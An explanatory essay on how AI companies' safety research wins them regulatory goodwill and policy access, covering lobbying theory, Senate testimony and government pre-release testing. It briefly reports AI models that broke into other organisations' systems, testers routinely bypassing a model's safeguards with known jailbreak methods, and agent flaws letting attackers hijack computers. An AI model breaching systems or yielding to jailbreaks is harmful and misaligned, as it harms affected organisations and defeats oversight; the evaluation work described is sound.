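# How alignment research earns AI companies regulatory goodwill and access to policymaking

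## How a record of safety research could win influence over policy

Companies that build advanced AI systems also study the dangers of those systems, and many publish what they find. Part of this work is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and to detect when they don't. Safety research includes alignment research as well as tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards against misuse, and security. The same companies testify to legislatures, give unreleased models to government testers, and comment on draft rules. People who follow AI policy disagree about how much the research explains the companies' access to policymakers, and about whether the public benefits from the arrangement.

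Suppose that before releasing a new model, a company lets a safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, run experiments on it for a few weeks. Such testing by an outside body before release is called pre-deployment testing. The company also shares the results of its own tests. The institute's staff learn things about the model that nobody outside the company could otherwise know. Six months later, the ministry above the institute starts to write a rule on which tests developers must run, and its officials call the company's researchers, who invented several of those tests. The company sees the draft before its competitors do and suggests wording for it, though nobody has paid or promised anything.

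Some of what the company supplies here is available from no one else. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists tasks for which only a developer of the most capable models could take primary responsibility. The tasks include researching alignment and control, and giving governments models to test for national security risks before release. His claim seems stronger for providing models than for research, since university researchers already study alignment on the models they can get.

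Regulatory goodwill is the readiness of officials and legislators to trust a company's statements and to treat it leniently or as a partner. In the example, the ministry would show goodwill if it accepted the company's test results without repeating the tests. Policy access means having opportunities to influence rules when others have none or must wait for them, such as the early look at the draft. Nothing in the example yet establishes regulatory capture, a much more serious charge, which occurs when an industry acts to turn regulation away from the public interest and toward its own.

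A company can gain access to policymakers without their goodwill. A committee may summon a chief executive because its members distrust the company, so testifying is weak evidence of trust, but the hearing is still valuable to the company. *Market reactions to non‐market strategy*, by Jason Ridge and colleagues, ranks testimony before Congress among the kinds of government access that firms seek most. The University of Arkansas' *How Investors React to Congressional Testimony* reports that the same researchers found that investors respond favourably to a company's testimony, and more so when the legislator's tone is negative.

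### Expertise that officials lack

Few of the officials who write rules on AI have the staff to work out how to test a model for deception or for its usefulness in a cyberattack. A company that has already done the research can save them the work. Political science offers an explanation for why this kind of help brings influence. Studies of the US Congress going back to the 1960s found that lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if lobbyists are trying to buy votes or change minds. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, proposed that lobbyists give sympathetic legislators a subsidy of policy analysis, political intelligence and labour to help them advance a goal that both sides share.

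Legislators care about several issues at once, but they have limited staff time and must work at an issue to have much effect on it. A lobbyist follows a few issues and knows them well. Hall and Deardorff represent the legislator's problem as a budget line, like the one economists use for a household choosing between two goods, with progress on the lobbyist's issue on one axis and progress on everything else on the other. In this model, lobbying moves the line without changing the legislator's preferences.

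The form of a company's help affects how an office divides its time, as some invented figures show. Suppose an office has 40 staff hours a week and spends 10 of them on AI, and a company gives it a finished briefing that saves 10 hours. If the office keeps dividing its time in the same proportions, AI gets only 2.5 of those hours, and the other 7.5 go to highways and farm bills. Hall and Deardorff think a matching grant is the better comparison, because a lobbyist's help is usually of no use unless the office also does some of the work. Suppose instead that the company's researchers contribute one hour for each hour an aide spends with them. The office might then move 5 of its own hours to AI. With its 15 hours matched, AI gets 30 hours of work and everything else drops from 30 to 25, even though the legislator's views haven't changed.

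If AI companies gain influence in this way, they can be expected to share their research mainly with legislators and officials who already favour the kind of rules they want. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to leave opponents alone and to spend little on the undecided. Expertise would then affect how far a sympathetic bill gets and what it contains more than it affects which policymakers support the company's position.

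The theory also explains why legislators listen to groups that can't help them at election time. Hall and Deardorff point to think tanks and non-profits that congressional offices regularly ask to testify, although few of them have a political action committee. A non-profit with good AI researchers could supply the same subsidy as a company, except where the work needs an unreleased model. If a congressional committee hears from the company but not from independent researchers who know the same things, something other than expertise probably explains the choice.

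Hall and Deardorff give reasons to doubt the most obvious explanation of political influence, that interest groups simply buy it with campaign contributions. The median contribution from a political action committee, the body through which a US interest group gives to candidates, was well under $1,000, which seems too little to buy a busy legislator's time. Their figures are two decades old and cover only direct gifts to candidates, so they don't show what larger sums can buy through other channels.

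Officials can believe information from an interested party partly because the two will deal with each other again. Hall and Deardorff observe that a lie can ruin a lobbyist on Capitol Hill, and that a reputation for milder evasions can lose them access. But this only deters lobbyists if someone can find out. Farmers can contradict a false claim about a farm bill, but very few people outside an AI company could do the same for an internal test on an unreleased model. Officials who rely on the company's expertise therefore have an unusually strong reason to want their own testers.

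Hall and Deardorff built their theory to fit patterns that other researchers had already found, and left its more distinctive predictions for later tests. They also wrote about legislators, who have small staffs and many issues to cover. A specialist agency with its own laboratory would need the subsidy less.

### Reputation

Officials who cannot judge a company's technical work may rely on its reputation instead. In *Gaining Access by Doing Good*, Werner (2015) argued that policymakers use a firm's reputation for social responsibility as a rule of thumb when deciding whom to let in. He compared the perceived social responsibility of large US companies in the S&P 500 with their testimony before Congress over eleven years, also using data on their political activity and finances. Firms with stronger reputations got more access. As Werner had predicted, the relationship also varied with how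 active a firm already was in politics and with the policymakers' party.

A British study found a similar pattern. In *In Good Company?*, Kollman and Favotto counted how often companies in the FTSE 350, a comparable UK index, met ministry officials between 2010 and 2017, and how often parliamentary committees invited those companies to testify. Companies with better ratings for environmental, social and governance practice had more access, though the effect differed between ministries and Parliament. Kollman and Favotto also interviewed 20 public officials about why a responsible reputation matters to them.

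A bad reputation also seems to reduce a company's access to policymakers. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Mary-Hunter McDonnell discussed research with Werner on companies that activists had boycotted. Politicians returned more of those companies' campaign contributions and invited them to fewer hearings. Boycotts are useful evidence because they happen at a particular time, so one can compare a company's standing before and after. The effect of a good reputation is harder to isolate, because it builds slowly alongside a company's size, profits and political ambitions, and a company may cultivate it in order to get a hearing. Werner's data on finances and political activity reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

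It is unclear how much of this carries over to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies with the most prominent safety research, did not exist in the years that Werner studied. He also measured perceptions of social responsibility in general, which can differ greatly from companies' conduct. Raghunandan and Rajgopal, in *Do the Socially Responsible Walk the Talk*, examined two large funds that select stocks for social responsibility and found barely any correlation between the funds' choices and companies' records of breaking federal environmental and labour law. If professional raters with a narrow brief do that badly, a legislator's impression of which AI company is safest may also be unreliable.

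The subjects on which officials consult a company can help show whether its influence comes from expertise or reputation. Expertise in alignment gives officials a reason to consult a company about model testing, but no particular reason to consult it about export controls or employment. If a company's safety research also gained it access to officials on those subjects, it would be benefiting from its reputation.

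### Costly signals and cheap talk

Economists have a more precise way to ask what an observer can learn from a company's behaviour. In *Job Market Signaling*, Michael Spence (1973) considered employers who cannot see how able an applicant is. These employers can learn about ability from a degree, even one that teaches nothing, if able people can earn it with less money or effort than others. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) considered a better-informed party whose message takes no money or effort to send. Such "cheap talk" can still inform the listener when the two sides' interests are close. The message becomes vaguer as their interests diverge, and past a certain point a sensible listener ignores it.

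A company's statement that it takes safety seriously is cheap talk, since any company can say the same. Safety research might be a costly signal, one that informs observers because a company that doesn't take safety seriously would find it too expensive to imitate. That depends on the costs, which the following example illustrates with invented figures.

Suppose access to policymakers is worth 100 to any AI company. Honest safety research costs a careful company 60 and a careless one 130, because honest tests of a carelessly built model turn up problems that delay releases. Legislators can't see how careful a company is. They see only whether it has a research record, and they give access to companies that have one.

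| Company and what it does | Value of access | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful company, honest research | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Careless company, honest research | 100 | 130 | −30 |
| Careless company, imitation of research | 100 | 80 | 20 |

If honest research is the only kind available, only careful companies do it. Legislators who initially thought that half of all companies were careful can then identify the careful ones by whether they do the research.

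Research records stop being informative if careless companies can imitate them. Suppose a careless company can produce something that looks like safety research for 80 by studying the questions least likely to yield bad news, publishing the reassuring results and withholding the rest. It gains 20 by doing so. Both companies now have research records, so legislators are back to guessing, with a one-in-two chance of being right. They may eventually notice and stop rewarding research at all, in which case the careful company gets nothing for the 60 it spends.

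The careful company therefore has a selfish reason to want research that is hard to fake. If outside testers with free access to the model raised the cost of a passable imitation from 80 to 110, the careless company would lose 10 by imitating, and the signal would work again. The careful company would probably welcome external evaluators and rules that force everyone to publish unfavourable results, while a careless company would prefer that everyone choose their own tests.

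If the value of access rises to 150, imitation is profitable again even with the outside testers in place, since the careless company spends 110 and comes out 40 ahead. Testers good enough to make imitation impossible would not restore the signal either, because the careless company would then gain 20 from honest research. Both companies would do it, and a research record would still not help legislators tell them apart. That outcome is not obviously bad, since the public would have twice as much honest research as when only the careful company did any.

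The example leaves out that much safety research pays for itself. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves the product, and interesting research attracts staff. Even a careless company would do such research, whatever legislators thought of it. Stronger evidence that a company takes safety seriously comes from actions that hurt its business, such as delaying a launch because of a test result or publishing a finding that competitors can quote against it.

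### Acting before the law does

A company can also affect policy without meeting officials, by removing the demand for a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains how this can work for pollution. Citizens who want a law must spend time and money organising for it. When firms clean up voluntarily, citizens have less to gain from a law, and if the remaining gain isn't worth the time and money, they don't campaign. The paper reports some evidence of this from data on toxic chemicals, which show that US firms cut their releases more where growing membership of conservation groups made regulation more of a threat.

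In an invented example, a law would be worth 50 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 20, leaving a net gain of 30. If a company voluntarily provides 31 of the 50, the remaining 19 no longer justifies a campaign. The public gets 31 instead of 30, and the company avoids the most expensive part of the law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett showed that self-regulation leaves everyone better off in this way under certain conditions. But the result depends on the public knowing what the voluntary measures are worth and on the measures lasting. A company can withdraw a promise more easily than a legislature can repeal a statute, and if it does so after the campaigners have disbanded, they must bear the cost of organising again.

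The AI industry's nearest equivalent is the safety framework, a document in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. A legislator who reads a good framework may decide that a law can wait, which is the only outcome the pollution model covers. She may also copy the framework into a bill, in which case the company will have written part of the law.

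If companies act to forestall law, new commitments should appear when a bill is close to passing and lapse as the threat recedes. Officials may also openly offer leniency in return for care. Ball proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify AI developers who opt in. In return, the developers would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits over harm) when customers misuse their models. Leniency toward a careful company is usually left to officials' informal discretion, but Ball's scheme would write it into statute, where outsiders could at least read the terms and argue about them.

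### Capture, and what would prove it

None of these four routes is improper in itself. A government that refused to hear the people who know most about a technology would write bad rules. The worry is that those people also have the most to gain. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies this idea to technology companies, along with Mancur Olson's point that a handful of firms that each stand to gain a great deal from a rule will organise, while millions of people who each lose a little will not. Dickinson argues that regulators' lack of expertise makes the problem worse, because agencies that cannot follow a new technology turn to the regulated industry for guidance. Dickinson concludes that legislatures should mostly leave new technologies to the general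 law of fraud, contract and harm, though one can accept the diagnosis and still think this remedy goes too far.

Later scholars found Stigler's account of capture too sweeping. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2013) treat capture as a matter of degree. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, while weak capture means that industry influence spoils part of a rule that is still worth having. This matters for AI policy because evidence of weak capture is a reason to repair a rule, though people often cite it as a reason to have none.

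Moral argument and commercial interest can also support the same regulation. Bruce Yandle (1983) named this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after the laws that closed American liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on principle, bootleggers gained a day without legal competition, and politicians could help the bootleggers while citing the Baptists' reasons. In AI, the people who fear a catastrophe would be the Baptists, and a large developer whose smaller rivals cannot afford compliance would be the bootlegger. A company with a serious alignment team may be both. Its researchers can believe their testimony while its lawyers see that the proposed rule would hurt competitors, so showing that the researchers are sincere or that the company profits does not settle why the company supports the rule.

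Safety research connects most directly with what Wendy Wagner (2010) named information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises her argument that well-resourced participants submit so much technical information that they gain an advantage in rulemaking. The term is also used more broadly for the influence companies gain when regulators depend on evidence those companies produce or select. The broader sense fits AI better, because a company hardly needs to overwhelm regulators with documents if it alone decides which experiments to run on its models and which results to publish. An official can read all the published results carefully, find every statement true, and still come away with the company's view of which risks matter. Tran and colleagues also cite work by Yew and Judge showing how technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight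 toward voluntary standards that favour AI firms.

Tran and colleagues repeat Carpenter's warning that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. Carpenter's standard has three parts: an account of what the public interest required, a shift in policy away from it and toward the industry, and action by the industry that plausibly caused the shift. Take a law that obliges every developer to publish a safety framework. A company that already publishes one pays almost nothing to comply, while a rival without one must hire people. The law suits the first company, but legislators may have chosen it because a tried practice is safer to mandate than an untried one, and perhaps the public wanted frameworks from every developer. To establish capture, a critic would have to show that legislators could have adopted a better rule and that the company's efforts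 are the reason they didn't. The same standard applies to the company's defenders, who cannot show that a rule serves the public merely by showing that the company disliked parts of it.

Three questions matter when an AI company with a research record gains access to rulemaking. The first is whether the research won that access, or whether the company would have got it anyway through its size, its spending, or its possession of a model that the government needed to see. The best evidence would be a comparison with companies that are similar except in their research. The second is whether the company changed the rule. Comparing successive drafts with what the company asked for can provide good evidence of this, but its presence at a meeting proves little. The third is whether the change benefited the public, the company at its rivals' expense, or, as in Yandle's Sunday laws, both.

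## Testimony to legislatures, 2023 to 2026

The US Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held six hearings called "Oversight of A.I." in 2023 and 2024. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified at the first, on 16 May 2023, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, testified at the second, on 25 July. Both men described their companies' safety work and proposed rules. The transcripts include the senators' replies, so readers can look for signs that the research affected how senators responded.

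### Altman asks for licences

Altman mostly described procedures. According to Justin Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush transcript of the hearing, he said that OpenAI had tested GPT-4, then its newest model, for more than six months before releasing it. The testing included red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and checks for dangerous capabilities. He claimed that GPT-4 was more likely to answer truthfully and to refuse harmful requests than any widely used model of similar ability. His opening statement gave no figures to support this comparison and no example of a test that GPT-4 had failed, so senators had only OpenAI's reputation to rely on.

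Chris Coons, a Democrat, asked how OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough to release. Altman answered that OpenAI, which also ran the tests, had used part of those six months to decide what its standards would be.

Coons also asked about constitutional AI, a technique in which developers give a model written principles to guide its behaviour, and whether it would work better than training the model on every kind of harmful content. Altman replied that giving models values at the outset was very important, and that training on human feedback was another way to do it. Constitutional AI was Anthropic's method, but the company had no witness at the hearing. A senator therefore already knew about Anthropic's alignment research ten weeks before Amodei testified. This is some of the better evidence that senators noticed this kind of work, though it doesn't establish that the research got Amodei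 his invitation.

Altman's policy proposals drew a stronger response than his account of testing. He suggested that the government license the development and release of models above a capability threshold and require developers to test them. He also supported independent audits and international standards, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them." Lindsey Graham, a Republican, wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences, and Altman agreed.

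Christina Montgomery of IBM fared worse with Graham. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and rely on existing agencies. Graham told her he couldn't understand how anyone could think such a transformative technology didn't need its own agency. Montgomery had also described her company's safeguards, including an internal ethics board, so Graham seems to have treated the two witnesses differently because of their positions on regulation. Congressional hearings on technology are usually antagonistic, according to Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI*, and a chief executive who asked for a regulator gave senators less to argue with.

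Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had no reason to help OpenAI, also wanted a new agency, and he proposed a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs. He told senators that the big technology companies' plan came down to "trust us", and that OpenAI had drifted from its original mission and become beholden to Microsoft. The hearing doesn't show whether Graham would have been less keen on licensing if Marcus alone had asked for it.

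Some of OpenAI's access to senators was private. Blumenthal thanked Altman and Montgomery for meeting privately with senators to help guide what the senators would do. Those meetings may have mattered more than the testimony, but no public transcript of them exists.

### Amodei reports a finding

On the day of Amodei's hearing, Axios (2023) described him as the head of a company known for deploying AI slowly and carefully. In Werner's study of large US companies, those with a reputation for responsibility testified to Congress more often, and Anthropic fits that pattern. But Amodei also presented the result of an investigation, which Altman had not done.

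Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told senators that Anthropic had spent six months studying the risk of biological weapons with biosecurity experts, to find out whether AI models could help people misuse biology. Some steps toward causing harm require knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google, which protects the public. Amodei reported that models could supply some of this knowledge, but incompletely and unreliably. He expected a substantial risk that, without safeguards, models would be able to supply all of it in two to three years.

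Such a finding is worth more to a legislator than a statement that the company tests carefully, because it describes a specific danger and reflects badly on the company's own product. Senators still couldn't check it, because Amodei gave no success rates and didn't say how many experts took part or which models they tested. He had a good reason to be vague, since details could help an attacker. He offered a private briefing to any senator who wanted more, and said that Anthropic had already briefed a number of government officials, who found the results disquieting. Research that is too dangerous to publish therefore gives a company a reason to meet officials, who have few other sources for the evidence. Amodei did point out that Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had raised similar concerns before the Senate in March.

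The forecast had less support than the finding because Amodei offered no way to convert growth in AI systems' power into the chance that a model could supply a missing step in making a weapon. He measured a system's power by multiplying the number of chips used in training, their speed, and the effectiveness of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, that their speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together, these rates imply that power was growing roughly 6- to 20-fold a year. He called his prediction a straightforward extrapolation, and senators had to accept his judgement that the trend would carry over to biology.

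At least one senator had read Amodei's written statement before he spoke. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) shows that Blumenthal's opening remarks attributed the pace of AI to the number of chips, their speed and the effectiveness of algorithms, the same factors in the same order as the statement. He also said that severe biological dangers might be two years away. The matching words are decent evidence that the testimony affected how the chairman explained the problem, though they don't show that it changed what he wanted to do about it.

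Amodei asked Congress to require every new model to pass safety tests during development and again before release. He wanted outside evaluators and the government's national security experts to take part, and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, oversee the process. He said Congress should also fund research on testing, because the science was immature and regulation without good measurement would be a rubber stamp. He acknowledged that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary. Chief executives rarely say this, but Anthropic risked little by it while no such law was close to passing. Anthropic also already did much of the testing he wanted to make compulsory, so his proposal could have reflected either caution or the company's convenience.

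Two leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, testified beside Amodei. They asked for as much regulation as he did, and in places more. Bengio wanted licences for developers and independent audits. Russell also supported licensing, and said companies should have to withdraw any system that broke the rules until they could show it would not happen again. When Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, asked whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, Russell said no. Blumenthal's own list of possible rules included licensing and independent testing, both of which he could by then have taken from either companies or their critics.

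Amodei's research also helped him answer questions on other subjects. He cited constitutional AI when Blumenthal asked about election misinformation and again when Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, asked what Google might do with Anthropic's technology. Hawley later raised a newspaper report that contractors in Kenya had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour screening disturbing material for ChatGPT. Amodei explained that constitutional AI uses one copy of a model to help train another, which reduces the need for such work. Hawley said he was glad Anthropic was taking a different course, and added that senators would hold the company to it. Constitutional AI was designed to control a model's behaviour, but it had also earned Anthropic some goodwill on labour practices. The credit was partly deserved, since the technique does replace some human labour.

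Before he turned to the Kenyan contractors, Hawley had asked about the chip supply and how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect AI production. Amodei said he wasn't an economist. His company needs the chips, and he had made a secure supply of them the first recommendation in his statement. That is a simpler explanation for the questions than his reputation as a safety researcher, though such a reputation may be part of why senators consult a researcher on geopolitics.

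### Whose ideas senators repeated

Rachel Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined all six hearings, about 15 hours of testimony, to see how the industry shaped senators' understanding of AI. She classified the witnesses by the interest they represented and grouped short passages by theme. She found that senators took up three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies must lead because their technology carries American values. She called the third idea "AI nationalism".

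Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but her figures are inconsistent. She counts 21 witnesses in one place and calls industry representatives "ten of sixteen" in another. The 21 people listed in the appendix are a more mixed group than she describes.

| Leach's classification | Witnesses | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 | Altman, Amodei, executives from IBM, Nvidia and Microsoft, and the heads of three smaller companies |
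| Technology industry and another field | 3 | Marcus, Bengio and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher |
| Formerly technology industry | 2 | Helen Toner of Georgetown University and William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI |
| No technology industry label | 8 | Four academics, three media representatives and a state official |

On the narrow count, 8 of the 21 witnesses, or 38 percent, came from the technology industry. Including everyone with a present or past connection to the industry raises the figure to 13, or 62 percent, but that counts Marcus as a voice for the industry even though he spent much of his testimony criticising OpenAI. The narrow count seems to me a fairer measure of who spoke for companies.

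The order of events is a bigger problem for Leach's argument. To show a senator sharing the industry's belief in AI's benefits, she quotes Durbin calling its potential enormous, but he said this in his opening remarks at the first hearing, before any witness had spoken. She also pairs William Dally of Nvidia, who said the genie was out of the bottle, with Senator Cory Booker, who said nobody could put it back, to show a shared belief that AI is unstoppable. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Senators may have picked up these beliefs from companies in private meetings or from the press, but not from testimony that hadn't yet happened.

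Leach's evidence on nationalism is somewhat stronger. Altman said in his opening statement that American leadership was critical, and later in the same hearing Coons expressed concern about Chinese AI and asked how to promote AI that strengthens democracy. But Coons would probably have been thinking about China anyway. The largest claim about benefits that Leach quotes came from Russell, an academic, who put the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

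Leach also writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation that limited AI companies' power. This is hard to reconcile with the transcripts, in which Altman agreed that an agency should be able to revoke a company's licence and Blumenthal himself proposed licensing. Her claim is better supported when it comes to a pause in AI development. Bengio and Russell had both signed an open letter calling for a pause, but testifying did not get the idea serious consideration. Blumenthal told them at the hearing that he didn't think a pause would happen.

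The study has no comparison group, such as senators who missed the hearings or hearings without industry witnesses. It also does not test whether safety research caused any of the invitations. Nvidia, IBM and Microsoft all sent witnesses, which suggests that a company could be invited because of its size or place in the industry. None of the three ideas that Leach identifies depends on safety research, so a company could spread them without employing alignment researchers.

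### Altman returns

Altman testified to Congress on 8 May 2025 for the first time since 2023 (Goldman, 2025). This time the Senate Commerce Committee called the hearing, titled "Winning the AI Race". Tech Policy Press described a notable change of posture. Altman and the other executives urged a hands-off approach and asked lawmakers to support investment in AI infrastructure and worker training. The committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, attacked European-style rules at the same session.

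Fortune (2025) contrasted this with Altman's earlier proposal for a federal agency to license and audit AI models. It also noted that the hearing gave him an ideal opportunity to discuss OpenAI for Countries, an international extension of the company's $500 billion data centre project, announced the day before. Altman's description of OpenAI changed much less than his position on regulation, which went from asking for strict rules in 2023 to asking for very few in 2025. In 2023 he called OpenAI an unusual company, and he opened his written *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025) by insisting that it was not a normal company and never would be.

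Altman may have changed his mind, or he may have been telling each committee what it wanted to hear. Under Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, a company would likely emphasise different goals before Blumenthal and before Cruz. In either case, his support for licensing in 2023 was a poor guide to what OpenAI asked for two years later, and senators who took it as a sign of the company's character may have read too much into it.

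The other witnesses came from Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. For a hearing about computing capacity, a company's data centres were reason enough to invite it. Anthropic continued to use research in its testimony, presenting findings to House committees in 2025. Research still gave companies something to tell Congress after the Senate's enthusiasm for licensing had faded, but they could be invited to testify without it.

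### Advising legislators and answering to them

A company has the most influence at a hearing when legislators ask it what the law should be. At the first hearing, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses which reforms they would enact if they were "queen or king for a day", and urged them to tell Congress how to get it right. A company with a testing programme has an advantage in answering such a question because it can propose rules based on work it has already done.

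Holding a company to account requires questions about its conduct, and usually some information that the company didn't supply. Hawley asked Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic. When Amodei couldn't give an exact figure, Hawley read out press reports of a $300 million investment and a stake of at least 10 percent, and Amodei agreed that they sounded broadly correct. Blackburn asked Altman to commit OpenAI to getting artists' consent before training models on their copyrighted work. He replied that Jukebox, the music generator she had mentioned, was only a research release. He also said that creators deserved control over their work, but he didn't make the commitment.

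Other witnesses can help legislators question companies. When Altman answered a question about his worst fear by talking about jobs, Marcus pointed out that he hadn't really answered it. Altman then said he feared that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. Former employees may also know whether a company's account of its safety work is true. The subcommittee devoted the last hearing in the series, in September 2024, to former employees and other insiders. The four witnesses included Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, and Mitchell, a former research scientist at Google (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*).

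Testimony can also commit a company to a position it may later regret. Altman told Graham that OpenAI wasn't claiming protection under Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post. At the July hearing, Blumenthal said that he and Hawley had introduced a bill to deny AI companies that protection, based on what witnesses had told them. If the bill had become law, companies would have faced more lawsuits, partly because of their own testimony. Blumenthal also argued that giving private citizens a right to sue would be a good check, since agencies often become captives of the industries they regulate.

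In September 2026 Altman and Amodei also briefed the United Nations Security Council, and the Associated Press reported that they warned it about the risks of AI. Both men's companies had disclosed earlier that year that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, so a spotless safety record can't explain the invitation. The council had reason to hear from whoever was building the most powerful models, whether or not they had published good research.

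In October 2026 an Australian inquiry called OpenAI to answer for a breach involving a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The company had to explain a specific event, whereas the senators of 2023 had mostly asked for advice about future ones. Because the Australian government runs Medicare, it should have its own records to compare with OpenAI's account. The senators who heard about Anthropic's biology study had nothing similar to check it against.

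## Government testing of unreleased models, 2023 to 2026

Government testers can check some of what AI companies tell legislators, but only on models that the companies let them use. The UK and the US have each set up a safety institute since 2023, and companies have let both institutes test unreleased models, although neither country's law requires it. During this testing, company researchers and government staff work on the same technical problem, which gives them far more contact than a hearing does.

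### The promises of 2023

Four days before Amodei testified to the Senate in July 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Inflection promised at the White House to test their systems for security before release, with independent experts doing part of the testing, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The companies did not promise to give the government a model or to wait for anyone's approval.

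The White House and the companies both presented the promises as a step toward legislation. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called them an important first step. According to OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Congress had still not passed a general law on testing by autumn 2026.

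The July wording also left out many new models, because it applied only to those more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company whose best model was weaker than GPT-4 could therefore release a better one without testing it, as long as the new model was still weaker than GPT-4. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a second version from September, compares a new model with the same company's previous best. This change covered companies behind the leaders, which probably mattered more as other firms signed up.

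In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted governments and AI companies at a summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement on the session about testing, said that participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. The government's summary of the whole summit went further, reporting that countries and companies had agreed to "state-led testing" of those models before release. The statement is closer to what the companies had accepted, since it does not commit any of them to hand over a model.

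The statement also gave each government a role in seeing that outside evaluators test models developed in its own country. Most leading models came from American companies, so this gave the UK little claim to the ones it most wanted to see. The statement preserved the responsibilities of governments wherever a model is in use, but a British institute would still have to ask for access to an unreleased American model.

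xAI was one of the companies at the session. Elon Musk had founded it earlier that year and it had not yet released its first chatbot, so it can't have been included because of a long record of safety research.

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the institute's first task was to build tests in time for the models due in 2024. Sunak had said the previous June that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK early or priority access to their models. But in April 2024, Politico reported that the institute had not been able to test most of the leading companies' new models before release. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release testing.

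Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in every country and said Meta's main relationship was with the US institute. Clark's explanation gained some support two months later, when Anthropic gave the UK institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June. Testers need secure access to a model and enough time with it, and the company has to arrange both before launch.

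Still, the companies received credit for cooperating well before most of them supplied a model for testing. Anthropic, despite its reputation for safety, was no quicker to do so than Google DeepMind. In the terms of the first section, the promises of 2023 were mostly cheap talk, and officials could learn much more from which companies supplied a model.

### The first American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*). NIST announced at the time that the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after their public release, and would work with the companies on research into how to evaluate models and reduce their risks.

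The two companies' prominence in safety research is consistent with the idea that research earns access, but both also built some of the most capable models, which a government worried about national security would want to see whatever their makers had published. Google DeepMind also had a strong research record and highly capable models, but did not sign with the American centre until 2026. A strong research record was evidently not enough to put a company in the first group, though Google may have been slower to agree.

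The British and American institutes published the results of their first joint test in November 2024. They had examined an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its usefulness in biology and cyberattacks, its ability to write software and do AI research, and the strength of its safeguards. They compared it with earlier models, including OpenAI's o1-preview.

The two institutes got somewhat different results on hacking. The American testers used public exercises, of which the new Claude solved 32.5 percent and the best comparison model solved 35 percent. The British testers used a mix of public and private exercises, and Claude solved 36 percent of those at apprentice level, against 29 percent for the best comparison model. The exercises differed, so the results could both be right. But a company that ran only one of these tests could truthfully report that its model was behind its competitors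 or ahead of them, depending on which test it picked, which is a good reason to have more than one tester and not to let the company choose the tests.

The findings on safeguards were worse for Anthropic. The American testers tried publicly known ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse, and most worked. The British testers also found they could routinely get past the safeguards. The institutes noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' systems. They also described all their results as preliminary because their time and resources were limited.

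The institutes published their results four weeks after Anthropic released the model, so customers who started using it at launch could not take into account the results Anthropic already had. This delay is perhaps inevitable when testers examine a commercial secret.

### When testers found flaws

OpenAI's September 2025 account of its work with the American and British testers describes a more direct benefit. The American centre, by then renamed CAISI, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two security flaws that OpenAI didn't know about. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using and impersonated users on websites they had logged into.

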